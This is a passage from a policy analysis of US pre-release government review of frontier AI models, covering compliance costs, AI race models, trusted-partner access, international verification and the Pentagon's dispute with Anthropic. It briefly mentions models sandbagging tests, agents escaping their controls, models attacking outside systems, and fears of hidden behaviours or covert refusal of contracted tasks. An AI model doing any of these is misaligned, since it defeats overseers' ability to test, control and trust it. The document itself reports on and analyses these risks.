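Developers of open-weight models also escape review. The framework covers only closed models and states that nothing in it restricts open ones after their release, according to Axios. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that the best open models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. If every closed model came out 30 days later and open models kept to their schedule, the gap customers see would shrink to about three months, or to about one month with a 90-day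 delay. This effect on competition is larger than any the review has among closed labs that wait equally long, and it helps the developers whose work officials see least.

American firms can also decline to join. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in August, in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, that the NSA wants access to "all" AI models but that its deputy director didn't say which companies were taking part. A firm that stays out could launch up to 30 days before an equally advanced rival that joined. But it would risk national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation, so the analysis on Mondaq suggests that taking part may be nearly compulsory in practice. After the suspension of Fable 5, a lab would have to take that risk seriously.

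### Compliance costs

A lab that shows its models to the government needs engineers to set up access and answer questions, lawyers to negotiate confidentiality terms, and perhaps a secure facility and staff with security clearances. Most of these costs depend little on the size of the company. If they come to $4 million a year (an invented figure), they equal 0.02 per cent of revenue for a lab that earns $20 billion and 8 per cent for one that earns $50 million.

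Official estimates cover only parts of the work that review requires of labs. When the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed its reporting rule in September 2024, it expected the rule to apply to no more than 15 companies and to take them about 5,000 hours a year in total. If all 15 reported, that would be roughly 330 hours each, or two months' work for one person. The estimate covers filling in reports but not hosting testers, and nobody could compare it with the actual hours because the bureau never finalised the rule.

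When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements for a high-risk AI system worth about €170,000 would cost €6,000 to €7,000, and that verification could add €3,000 to €7,500. The total is 5 to 9 per cent of the system's price. These figures are for products such as software that screens job applicants. Lawmakers added the duties for general-purpose models later, so the estimate doesn't cover what a frontier lab pays to evaluate a model and write its Model Report.

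Supporters of more review have not shown what it would cost labs. The Federation of American Scientists wants federally funded research centres to assess models independently before agencies make their decisions. It admits that this would take more time and resources but calls that "manageable" because the centres already have secure facilities and technical staff. This is a reasonable argument about the government's costs, but the federation gives no figure and doesn't address what labs would spend.

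For a lab at the frontier, the cost of training is a much bigger obstacle than the cost of compliance. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, reaching the American threshold of 10^26 operations would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost $140 million. Compliance costs of $4 million would add 3 per cent. Reaching the European threshold of 10^25 would cost only $14 million, so the same compliance costs would add almost 30 per cent. A fixed compliance cost can therefore be a serious burden for a smaller company that has just crossed the European threshold.

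### Do large labs want review in order to shut out small ones?

On the day Trump signed the order, OpenAI called for mandatory CAISI testing of the most powerful models, arguing that democratic governments, not individual companies, should make decisions about AI safety. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggested that business interests also played a part, because mandatory reviews would favour large, well-funded companies and could shut cheap Chinese open models out of the American market. Anthropic's draft bill invites the same suspicion, although a company spokesperson called its proposals "sensible policies", according to *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, a Bloomberg report in The Business Times.

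The proposed thresholds count against the simplest version of this theory. According to Baker Botts, the framework behind Anthropic's bill would cover a developer of very large models only if it had more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. California and New York also apply most of their requirements only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A start-up earning $50 million would be exempt from Anthropic's rules unless its research spending passed the $1 billion threshold. By the time its revenue reached $500 million, the hypothetical $4 million would be less than 1 per cent of it.

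The theory also predicts that large companies will support review, but some fought it. Zuckerberg and Musk run two of the richest AI developers, and they lobbied against even a voluntary scheme. Axios described both companies as trying to catch up with the leaders. The two men may have thought any delay would hurt a challenger more than a leader, or they may simply have disliked regulation.

Large labs also have a commercial reason to want a single federal law because it would let them follow one set of rules instead of many different state ones. They would benefit from this whether or not the law kept any competitor out of the market. OpenAI proposed writing California's, New York's and Illinois's laws into federal law and then overriding the states, a plan that the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) calls "reverse federalism".

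The large labs may still support a rule out of self-interest, but their motives don't change how it affects small firms. Three features of the current arrangements could hurt smaller competitors, though nobody has shown that they do.

Some thresholds don't depend on a company's size. The European threshold is based only on computing power, and the one in the American order is based on a model's hacking ability. A small lab that found a cheap way to train a very capable hacking model could meet the American definition even if it had no legal department. But the framework will probably leave out many companies with less advanced systems, according to the people who briefed Axios.

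An exemption saves a small lab the cost of review but can also put it at a disadvantage, because companies that pass a review can tell customers so. A hospital choosing between two models may prefer the one that officials have tested. According to Nolan, smaller and open-source labs fear that the framework will push customers towards "government-approved" closed models. On the other hand, companies that are catching up would face fewer regulatory obstacles than the leaders. Which effect is larger depends on how much customers care about approval, and there is no public evidence on this yet.

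Secrecy is the third problem. Only the companies that attended the August meeting at the White House know what the framework contains. A small lab that wasn't invited can't design its tests or promise customers a launch date around rules it hasn't read. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, predicted something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's approach. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, also objects to the secrecy: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work."

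### What trusted partners gain

The order lets officials help choose the trusted partners but gives no criteria for choosing them. In its analysis on Mondaq, the law firm advises operators of critical infrastructure and other companies that use AI to consider approaching the agencies early, to "position themselves for trusted-partner designation". This advice suggests that the status has some value, although the firm may also be trying to attract clients.

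How much early access is worth to a partner depends on its business. If only one of two hospitals in different cities gets a new model early, the other loses time to protect itself but probably no revenue, because they don't compete for patients on the quality of their software patches. But suppose two security firms are bidding to check a bank's software. If the firm with the new model finds 40 flaws in a trial and its rival finds five, it could win a three-year contract because of one month's access. A software company with early access could build a product around the model and have it ready on the day the public gets access.

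Those left out include companies that would have paid for the model. When OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6, it complained that such a process "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners", as *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reported. OpenAI was also losing sales to those customers, but the complaint is fair, because a small security firm outside the list can't use the model to protect its clients.

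Supporters of a partner stage can reply that defenders get a head start only if somebody is left out. Labs also chose partners before the government had any say. But the White House reportedly blocked an earlier expansion of access to Mythos before Anthropic expanded it in June, so some companies had to wait because of officials, not the lab.

The commercial advantage is smaller if partners may use the model only to repair their own systems, or if the partner stage is short. A 13-day head start on GPT-5.6 is worth much less than the months that Anthropic's first partners had with Mythos Preview. An infrastructure company might also use its access only for defence, which is the intended use under the order.

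De Mooy says roughly 100 organisations had access through the government's informal process by August. She calls the arrangement "an industrial policy without accountability" and expects that researchers, smaller firms and civil society groups will never have the standing to negotiate a place. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks letting officials choose partners could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration (Tom's Hardware).

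Both are predictions about how officials will use their influence. Researchers could test De Mooy's prediction by comparing the size of the organisations that got access with the size of those that were refused. They could estimate the commercial advantage by checking whether partners later won more contracts than similar companies without access. Both comparisons require the list of trusted partners, which the administration had not published when it completed the framework.

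## Does knowing more about rivals' progress make an AI race safer?

In models of AI races, knowing more about rivals can make a race safer or more dangerous. The knowledge helps when competitors learn that they are far apart, because the leader can then usually be careful without losing its lead, but it does harm when they learn that they are close and a small advantage will decide who wins. These models cover what competitors know about each other, so they apply only indirectly to a government that sees a lab's progress and keeps what it sees secret.

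### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

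A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter *μ* is how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When *μ* is large, the teams' capabilities usually differ by more than a team could gain by dropping its precautions.

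Take two teams with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2. Team A has a capability of 1.5 and team B has 1.2. What happens depends on what they know:

- **Neither team knows any capability, even its own.** If a team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.005, but so does the chance that it wins and causes a disaster. The cut gains it nothing, so both teams choose complete safety and there is no risk.
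- **Each team knows only its own capability.** In this case the best choice is a safety level of half one's capability. A chooses 0.75 and B chooses 0.6. A wins by 0.75 to 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 25 per cent.
- **Both teams know both capabilities.** B gets nothing if it loses, so it is willing to drop all its precautions and score 1.2. A can hold it off only by cutting its own safety to 0.3, the size of its lead. A still wins, but the chance of disaster is now 70 per cent.

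If B's capability were 0.2 instead, A would learn that it was 1.3 ahead and could win with complete safety, so the same knowledge would reduce the chance of disaster from 25 per cent to zero.

The formulas in the paper give the average over all possible pairs of capabilities. The table applies them to three settings.

| Setting | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
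|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the first row, more information always increases the danger, which Armstrong and colleagues call "the curse of too much information". The second row shows that more information can also make the race safer. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the big risks, so the winner is reckless only if every team is weak. If they know everyone's capability, the leader becomes reckless whenever another team is close behind. At low values of *μ*, all the teams are often weak, and if they also dislike each other less, it is safer for them to know one another's capabilities.

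With five teams, roughly the number of American frontier labs, knowing rivals' capabilities makes almost no difference to safety, because nearly all the danger comes from the competition itself.

The first column is the safest in every row, but no government can restore the conditions it describes. In 2013 it was reasonable to assume that a team might not know its own capability, because nobody knew how hard advanced AI would be to build. Labs now measure their own models constantly and test their rivals' models on the day of release. Governments can still choose between the second and third columns, and that choice mainly concerns models that labs haven't released.

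### When a small lead doesn't decide the race

In that model, the team with the highest score always wins, even if its lead is tiny. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. Their competitors are two states developing a dangerous military technology, and the chance that A wins is:

*1 / (1 + exp(−m × A's lead in score))*

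The number *m* is the race's decisiveness, meaning how strongly a lead affects who wins. With a lead of 0.3, A wins 57 per cent of the time if *m* is 1 and 95 per cent of the time if *m* is 10. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the extreme case in which *m* is infinite, so any lead guarantees a win.

Whether public knowledge of capabilities makes a race safer depends on how much luck decides the winner. In a simulation with high enmity (0.9), public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m*, which sets how reliably the leader wins, was above about 6. At that level, a lead of 0.3 wins 86 per cent of the time. Below it, public knowledge was safer. When luck matters more, a state that cuts its precautions takes on the whole risk for only a slightly better chance of winning, so even close rivals stop finding it worthwhile.

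Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in the early stages of research and high near the end, or when a new technology improves on an old one. Frontier labs build each model on the last, which suggests high decisiveness, but they overtake each other so often that small leads haven't lasted, which suggests the opposite. A small lead would matter more if the leading lab's models could improve their successors so quickly that nobody else caught up, as Apollo Research fears. Public knowledge of capabilities may therefore be fairly safe today but become dangerous just when governments most want to know what labs have.

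A wide gap between rivals doesn't always make a race safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that a lagging state holds back from a risky technology until it catches up, provided that the rivals are only moderately hostile or the lagging state is not very capable. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an earlier model in which a wider gap raised the risk between bitter enemies. A state that expects to lose and hates the winner has little reason to be careful.

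Both race models also start by assuming that only the winner can cause a disaster. That assumption is already doubtful for AI, since models from more than one lab attacked outside systems in 2026. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions matter too, every state took fewer precautions, because each bore the full burden of its own caution and got only part of the benefit. With full enmity and no information about capabilities, making the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's can halve the level of safety each side chooses.

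Some safety precautions help a lab win a commercial race. A lab whose model leaks patients' records, for example, will lose hospitals as customers. Race models that treat safety as a handicap are more useful for studying precautions that customers never notice, such as monitoring how a lab's own staff use an unreleased model.

### Did better information calm past races?

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their argument with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built quickly to catch up. In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had only four long-range missiles, compared with its own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Soviets might have prevented the race by credibly showing what they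 had.

But the United States built most of these missiles after learning that it was ahead, and it had more than 1,000 by 1965. The Manhattan Project followed a similar course. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. Yet Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it became clear that Germany would lose the war. By the time someone corrects the false belief that started a race, budgets and careers that no longer depend on that belief may sustain the race.

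Two other cases fit the theory better. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States discovered how close the competition was and launched its own satellite within four months. South Africa, by contrast, assembled a nuclear weapon in secret in 1979 and five more by 1990, and no rival raced to match it. These cases illustrate the model but are poor tests of it, because the paper has only one example for each prediction and the missile race was mostly about the number of missiles, not skipping precautions.

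### Sharing methods can narrow the gap

In these models, information reveals the gap between competitors but doesn't change it. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom considered how sharing information can also narrow the gap. If labs publish their code and methods, they differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them end up near the front.

He worried that a leader in such a race could no longer take certain precautions and stay ahead. Suppose some essential safety work takes six months and can begin only once the system is finished. A lab with a shorter lead would lose first place by doing it. American labs usually overtake each other within weeks, so one that stopped for six months would almost certainly fall behind another. If its only rivals were Chinese labs, the average American lead of seven months would just cover the pause, but the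 smallest lead so far would not. Any precaution that makes the finished system slower or weaker creates the same problem.

Bostrom did not conclude that secrecy is always better. A closer race makes it harder for a small group to keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. He also thought that labs could plausibly do good by being open about their safety measures and goals, and he favoured letting outsiders supervise a project's plans. He was much less sure that openness about capabilities would help.

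Early visibility gives officials both reports on a lab's monitoring, the kind of openness Bostrom welcomed, and scores on hacking tests, the kind he doubted. But he was mainly thinking of publication. A score that only the government sees doesn't make the race closer, although one that leaks to a competitor might.

### When only the government knows

If officials learn how far each lab has got but neither share that information nor act on it, the labs know no more than before, and the models predict no change in their behaviour.

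Officials could reveal the gap selectively. In the example with two fiercely opposed teams, suppose they tell both teams only when this would make the leader more careful, which happens when the second team has less than half the leader's capability. Otherwise they say nothing, and each team acts on what it knows about itself. By the same formulas, the average chance of disaster would be 25 per cent, compared with 33 per cent with private knowledge and 42 per cent with public knowledge.

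This is the best case for a discreet government, but it probably wouldn't last. Once labs understood the policy, a lab that heard nothing would infer that its rival was close and start cutting corners. Officials who wanted to keep labs calm would also be tempted to exaggerate the gap between them, so a lab might not believe what it was told. And each message would reveal something a rival had disclosed in confidence.

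A government can avoid that last problem if the rival's model is already public. UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3 trailed the best American closed models at hacking, which gave any American lab that had feared it was level or ahead a reason to take more time. There is no public evidence that any lab did. The lead changes every few weeks, so these labs probably worry more about each other than about Moonshot AI, Kimi K3's developer.

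Officials could do more by acting on safety directly. In the earlier example, team A had a capability of 1.5 and team B had 1.2, both capabilities were known, and the chance of disaster was 70 per cent. If a government required a safety level of at least 0.6 from both teams, B's best possible score would fall from 1.2 to 0.6, so A could raise its own safety to 0.9 and still win. The chance of disaster would fall to 10 per cent, even though the teams would know no more or less than before.

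But if B is a foreign lab that the rule doesn't cover, A's best possible score is 0.9. B can beat that with a safety level just under 0.3, so A loses and the chance of disaster stays at about 70 per cent. Politicians who warn that safety rules will hand the lead to China are making this argument, and in the model they are right whenever the required safety level exceeds the leader's lead. With a lead of 0.7, A could obey the rule and still win.

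In either case, the government needs to measure how safe each team is. Pre-release testing can do part of this, so it is more useful for enforcing a common standard than for informing labs about each other.

### A government that wants to win

The government may be a competitor in the AI race as well as a referee. On 5 June 2026, three days after his order on frontier models, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes a plan to speed up the use of AI and give the most advanced systems to "warfighters and intelligence professionals". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the memorandum, which replaced one of President Biden's, as a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption. According to Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, it requires the Pentagon to update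 its policy on autonomous weapons and to buy advanced models from several vendors more quickly.

The NSA runs the order's classified test, and under the memorandum it also helps change how the national security agencies buy, use and protect AI. It may therefore want to use the models whose hacking ability it judges.

A government that examines AI models before release could unintentionally speed up a race. Large military contracts make winning more valuable, so a lab has more to lose if caution slows it down. Officials who had seen several unreleased models might tell one lab where its model lags behind the others. And a foreign government that knows the NSA examines the strongest American models could reasonably assume that the agency also uses them, and press its own labs to hurry.

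Parts of the memorandum could instead make a race safer. It calls for systems that are robust, steerable and controllable. Its measures against foreign theft, which Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes, could also calm a race, because a leader whose methods are secure from theft can take more time. Buying from several vendors means that the company in second place loses less. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the order and the memorandum together as a sign of a "more cautious, custodial stance".

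The memorandum is good evidence that the American government wants to lead in using AI. It is weaker evidence that early visibility makes labs race faster, because it concerns adoption, not training. No public record shows officials using test results to pressure a lab to move faster. In the same month as the memorandum, officials suspended one frontier model and persuaded OpenAI to restrict another.

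### Should one country test first?

The White House asked labs to let American officials see new models before UK AISI did, creating a small race between allies. A senior official told Politico that the government wanted time to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The official also said this had been American policy "with every new frontier model that comes out", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. But UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, so either the Americans had finished with it by then or the policy was newer than the official suggested.

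enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek account of the Politico report, explains that the White House's request put the two labs in an awkward position, because they could lose UK AISI's help if they complied or annoy the White House if they refused. Anthropic appears to have complied when it launched Mythos 5.1, and said it was working with the US government to extend access to other partners in the US and abroad.

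It is reasonable to argue that American officials should test a model before the British do, because they can order repairs on American networks and each additional government with access could leak the model. But British and American hospitals use much of the same software. When British testers find a flaw in it, the patch protects both countries, and making those testers wait may delay the patch for both. A second team also notices things the first one misses. UK AISI's finding about Astra's supply-chain attacks is an example of what Americans could lose by making the British wait until after a launch.

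The administration reversed course in October after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to a *Telegraph* report cited by LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Narayan was confident that UK AISI would be able to test the latest models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

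His answer also matters for the larger role that Britain wants. Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to be an "honest broker" between countries and to make frontier AI the main focus of Britain's G20 presidency. Britain's main qualification is UK AISI's expertise, which depends on access that Washington withdrew for several weeks. Chinese officials might reasonably wonder how freely the institute could report something that embarrassed the United States. Trump has dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", Business Standard reported.

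### What could rival governments verify?

The US–China dialogue on AI began in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither side gained a way to inspect the other's models, so each would have had to trust the other to keep any promise about frontier AI.

Early access could replace some of that trust with evidence. The table takes four claims that one government might make to another.

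| Claim | What the other government could check | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| "Our new model can't carry out serious cyberattacks." | Its experts could test a version with reduced safeguards. A single success would disprove the claim. | Deliberate underperformance, later versions, other models |
| "We haven't trained anything larger." | The number of chips and their power use put a ceiling on the training. | What the chips were doing below that ceiling |
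| "Our labs aren't using it to build its successor." | Very little, without people inside the labs | Nearly all internal use |
| "We report every serious incident." | Victims' records could confirm the incidents reported. | Incidents that nobody noticed |

The ceiling on training is the most promising of these checks, because it doesn't require access to any model. If a country had only 10,000 chips, a tenth of the cluster in the earlier example, other governments could be fairly sure that it hadn't completed a training run of 10^26 operations in under nine months. For a country with millions of chips, the ceiling would be too high to rule out much.

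Governments would also have to decide which facts are safe to exchange. If decisiveness is high, the most dangerous thing a government could tell a rival is that its own unreleased model is only slightly ahead. Claiming a large lead might calm the race, but Khrushchev's boast did the opposite, and every leader would like its rival to believe such a claim. To prove it, a government would have to let the rival test the model, which might reveal something worth copying.

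Safety techniques and accident reports are easier to share, since a state that learns how a rival's agents escaped their controls can improve its own controls without catching up in capability. American officials may soon have more of this information to share. Trump's new AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times.

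Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, proposed a more ambitious exchange, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency. The state that is behind agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They found that when the rewards for being first are high, this can prevent a race only if the gap between the two states is neither too small nor too large. The governments would therefore need a fairly accurate estimate of the gap to tell whether a deal was possible. After a deal, the leader would have to check that the other state had stopped, including inside its labs, where outsiders can see least.

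## Who checks the government once it has early access?

Officials who see models before release could use that access to favour friendly companies, put pressure on critics or get models for their own agencies. The best evidence of how far officials might go is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, although that dispute was over a contract and did not involve pre-release testing.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

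American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used its models.

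On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide its services without the restrictions. He threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk if it refused, or else to invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. He would thus be treating it as either a danger to national security or essential to it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused two days later.

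On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. The formal notices arrived on 4 March. That morning, the Pentagon official negotiating with Amodei emailed him that they were "very close" to a deal.

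The Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin halted the measures on 26 March and decided most of the claims in Anthropic's favour on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond first. The entire written justification was a four-page memo, which an official finished after Trump and Hegseth made their announcements. The memo cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile" dealings with the press as one reason the risk had grown. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but not that it could impose such broad penalties.

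The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one on 25 September. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed. The two judges did not doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on what a company does, not why. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

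The rulings can both stand because they concern different laws, and the majority in Washington said it had "no quarrel" with the California ruling's conclusions. But the majority rejected Anthropic's claim of retaliation, which Lin had accepted based on much the same events. For now, the Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work, while other agencies can still use it.

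Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not announced a decision by early December. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

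The September ruling could affect other labs if it survives. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* describes Anthropic's petition, which argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". Every major American lab trains its models to refuse some requests. CAISI helps labs strengthen those safeguards, so a lab that follows CAISI's advice could give another agency a reason to exclude it.

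Pre-release testing might also have offered the Pentagon a milder remedy for its remaining fear, that Anthropic would secretly alter a model before delivering it. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers already test each new Claude model before approving it, and Lin found nothing in the official record to explain why such tests would be insufficient. The Pentagon could have replied that testers often miss hidden behaviours, but it didn't make that argument in the record.

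### The NSA sets the test, applies it and uses the models

The Federation of American Scientists objects that Executive Order 14409 has the director of the NSA both set the standard for covered frontier models and decide whether a model meets it. As a result, the Federation argues, no outsider has both the authority and the expertise to catch an error.

Suppose the threshold is 70 points on the classified test, and a model from a company that has criticised the president scores 68. The director then lowers the threshold to 65. He might have learned that the test was harder than he thought, or the administration might want to examine that model. Outsiders who know neither the threshold nor the score can't tell which reason is the real one. They would find honest mistakes just as hard to see. The public knows about the router fault in UK AISI's Zero Energy test because the institute announced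 its results, but a similar fault in a classified test could go unnoticed for years.

The director does have to consult other officials. According to the think tank IAPS, the Commerce Department has input, through NIST, when the government sets the threshold. But NIST is not among those the director consults about an individual model. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the final decision therefore belongs to an intelligence agency instead of a civilian body.

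The NSA judges how dangerous frontier models are, but it also has its own uses for a model that is good at hacking. Anthropic briefed senior officials from several agencies on Claude Mythos Preview before it gave anyone outside the company access. The NSA began deploying the model in April, according to news reports that Lin cited, even though the Pentagon, which the NSA is part of, had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk the month before. There is no sign that officials used a safety review to obtain Mythos Preview, since Anthropic was offering it to government partners.

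Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute has called the order "a step in the right direction", but he worries that it could be weaponized. The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers* quotes his concern that the executive has "a great deal of discretion", because the criteria for a covered model aren't public and officials help choose trusted partners. An official who disliked a lab could call its model covered, use the full 30 days and propose partners the lab didn't want. The same official could give a friendlier lab three days and its own choice of customers, and each decision would look like ordinary judgement.

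The White House reportedly treated Mythos more strictly than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the spring. This is consistent with Londoño's fear, but also with the simpler explanation that Mythos was the first model of its kind and alarmed officials more.

A scholar quoted in ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* approves of the order not requiring licenses for AI models, but fears that its review process could give future administrations too much leverage over developers.

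### Why a lab may not feel free to refuse

The order sets no penalty for declining a review, but a lab will also consider the government's other powers. Officials buy the lab's products, can open investigations, and can demand export licences, as they did when they suspended Fable 5.

If a review would cost a lab $20 million in delayed sales and a serious dispute with the government would cost it $2 billion, the lab has a reason to accept the review even when no official threatens it. It should accept if it thinks refusing would raise the chance of a dispute by more than one percentage point.

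The $2 billion figure is hypothetical but plausible. Anthropic told the California court that the measures against it could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it in alarm. Trade associations told the same court that their members feared similar treatment. Seeing what happens to a competitor can therefore make a lab more careful.

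Not every lab gives in. Anthropic kept its two restrictions throughout, and Meta had no testing agreement with CAISI in May 2026, with no publicly known reprisal. A lab may also agree to a review because it wants the help, and outsiders can't tell whether it agreed for that reason or out of fear. A high participation rate is therefore little evidence of whether the scheme is voluntary in practice.

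American law limits this kind of pressure. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun group claimed that the head of New York's Department of Financial Services had pressed insurers to stop doing business with it because of its views. (The same department will soon receive frontier labs' safety reports.) The Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not use their power over companies to punish or suppress speech they dislike. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California relied on *Vullo* to reject the government's argument that a contract dispute could not involve protected speech.

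*Vullo* is more useful to a lab that has criticised officials than to one that only wants to keep its model private, because a lab relying on the case has to show that officials pressured it over something it said. Anthropic could show this partly because Trump and Hegseth had posted their reasons on social media. An official who quietly extended a review would leave much less evidence.

Courts are also slow compared with a release schedule. Lin acted quickly, but she still took 17 days from the filing of the lawsuit to halt the measures, more than half of a 30-day access period. Her final ruling took another five months. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. Its judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interference with the military during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's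 *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A lab that challenged a national security review could face the same reasoning.

### What the public can't see

A White House official confirmed in August 2026 that the review framework was finished but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the framework's tests and thresholds are classified but the framework is not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, so companies subject to the framework helped with a document that the public couldn't read.

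No one has to publish the results of a review, or even say that one took place, as CBS News noted in September. The public learned that GPT-6 Astra had gone through the process because OpenAI's chief executive mentioned it in an interview. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework.

The Protect Democracy Project's lawsuit produced 132 pages of records in September, but Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they disclosed the framework only "very partly". In early November, the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to hand over the key documents, The Information reported. There is no public sign that the administration has released the framework since.

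CAISI used to publish some of the missing information. In June, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told it to stop publishing model assessments while agencies carried out the executive order, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The White House also had CAISI take down its announcement of the new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI continued to test models internally. A White House spokeswoman did not directly address the reported instruction, but said the whole administration was working closely together.

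The Anthropic dispute may have affected the testers too. In April, the White House asked a former Anthropic researcher to resign only a few days after he started running CAISI, and some officials thought the dispute was the reason. If they were right, evaluators who want to keep their jobs would have reason to consider whom their findings might help.

CAISI still published some work after June. Its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI came out in July, but the finding that a Chinese model trailed American ones was unlikely to embarrass the White House. By November, CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Outsiders therefore lost most of what they had been able to check. The reports don't establish whether officials wanted to hide particular findings, keep useful details from attackers,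 or just win an argument over which agency should run the tests.

### Free speech and compulsory reports

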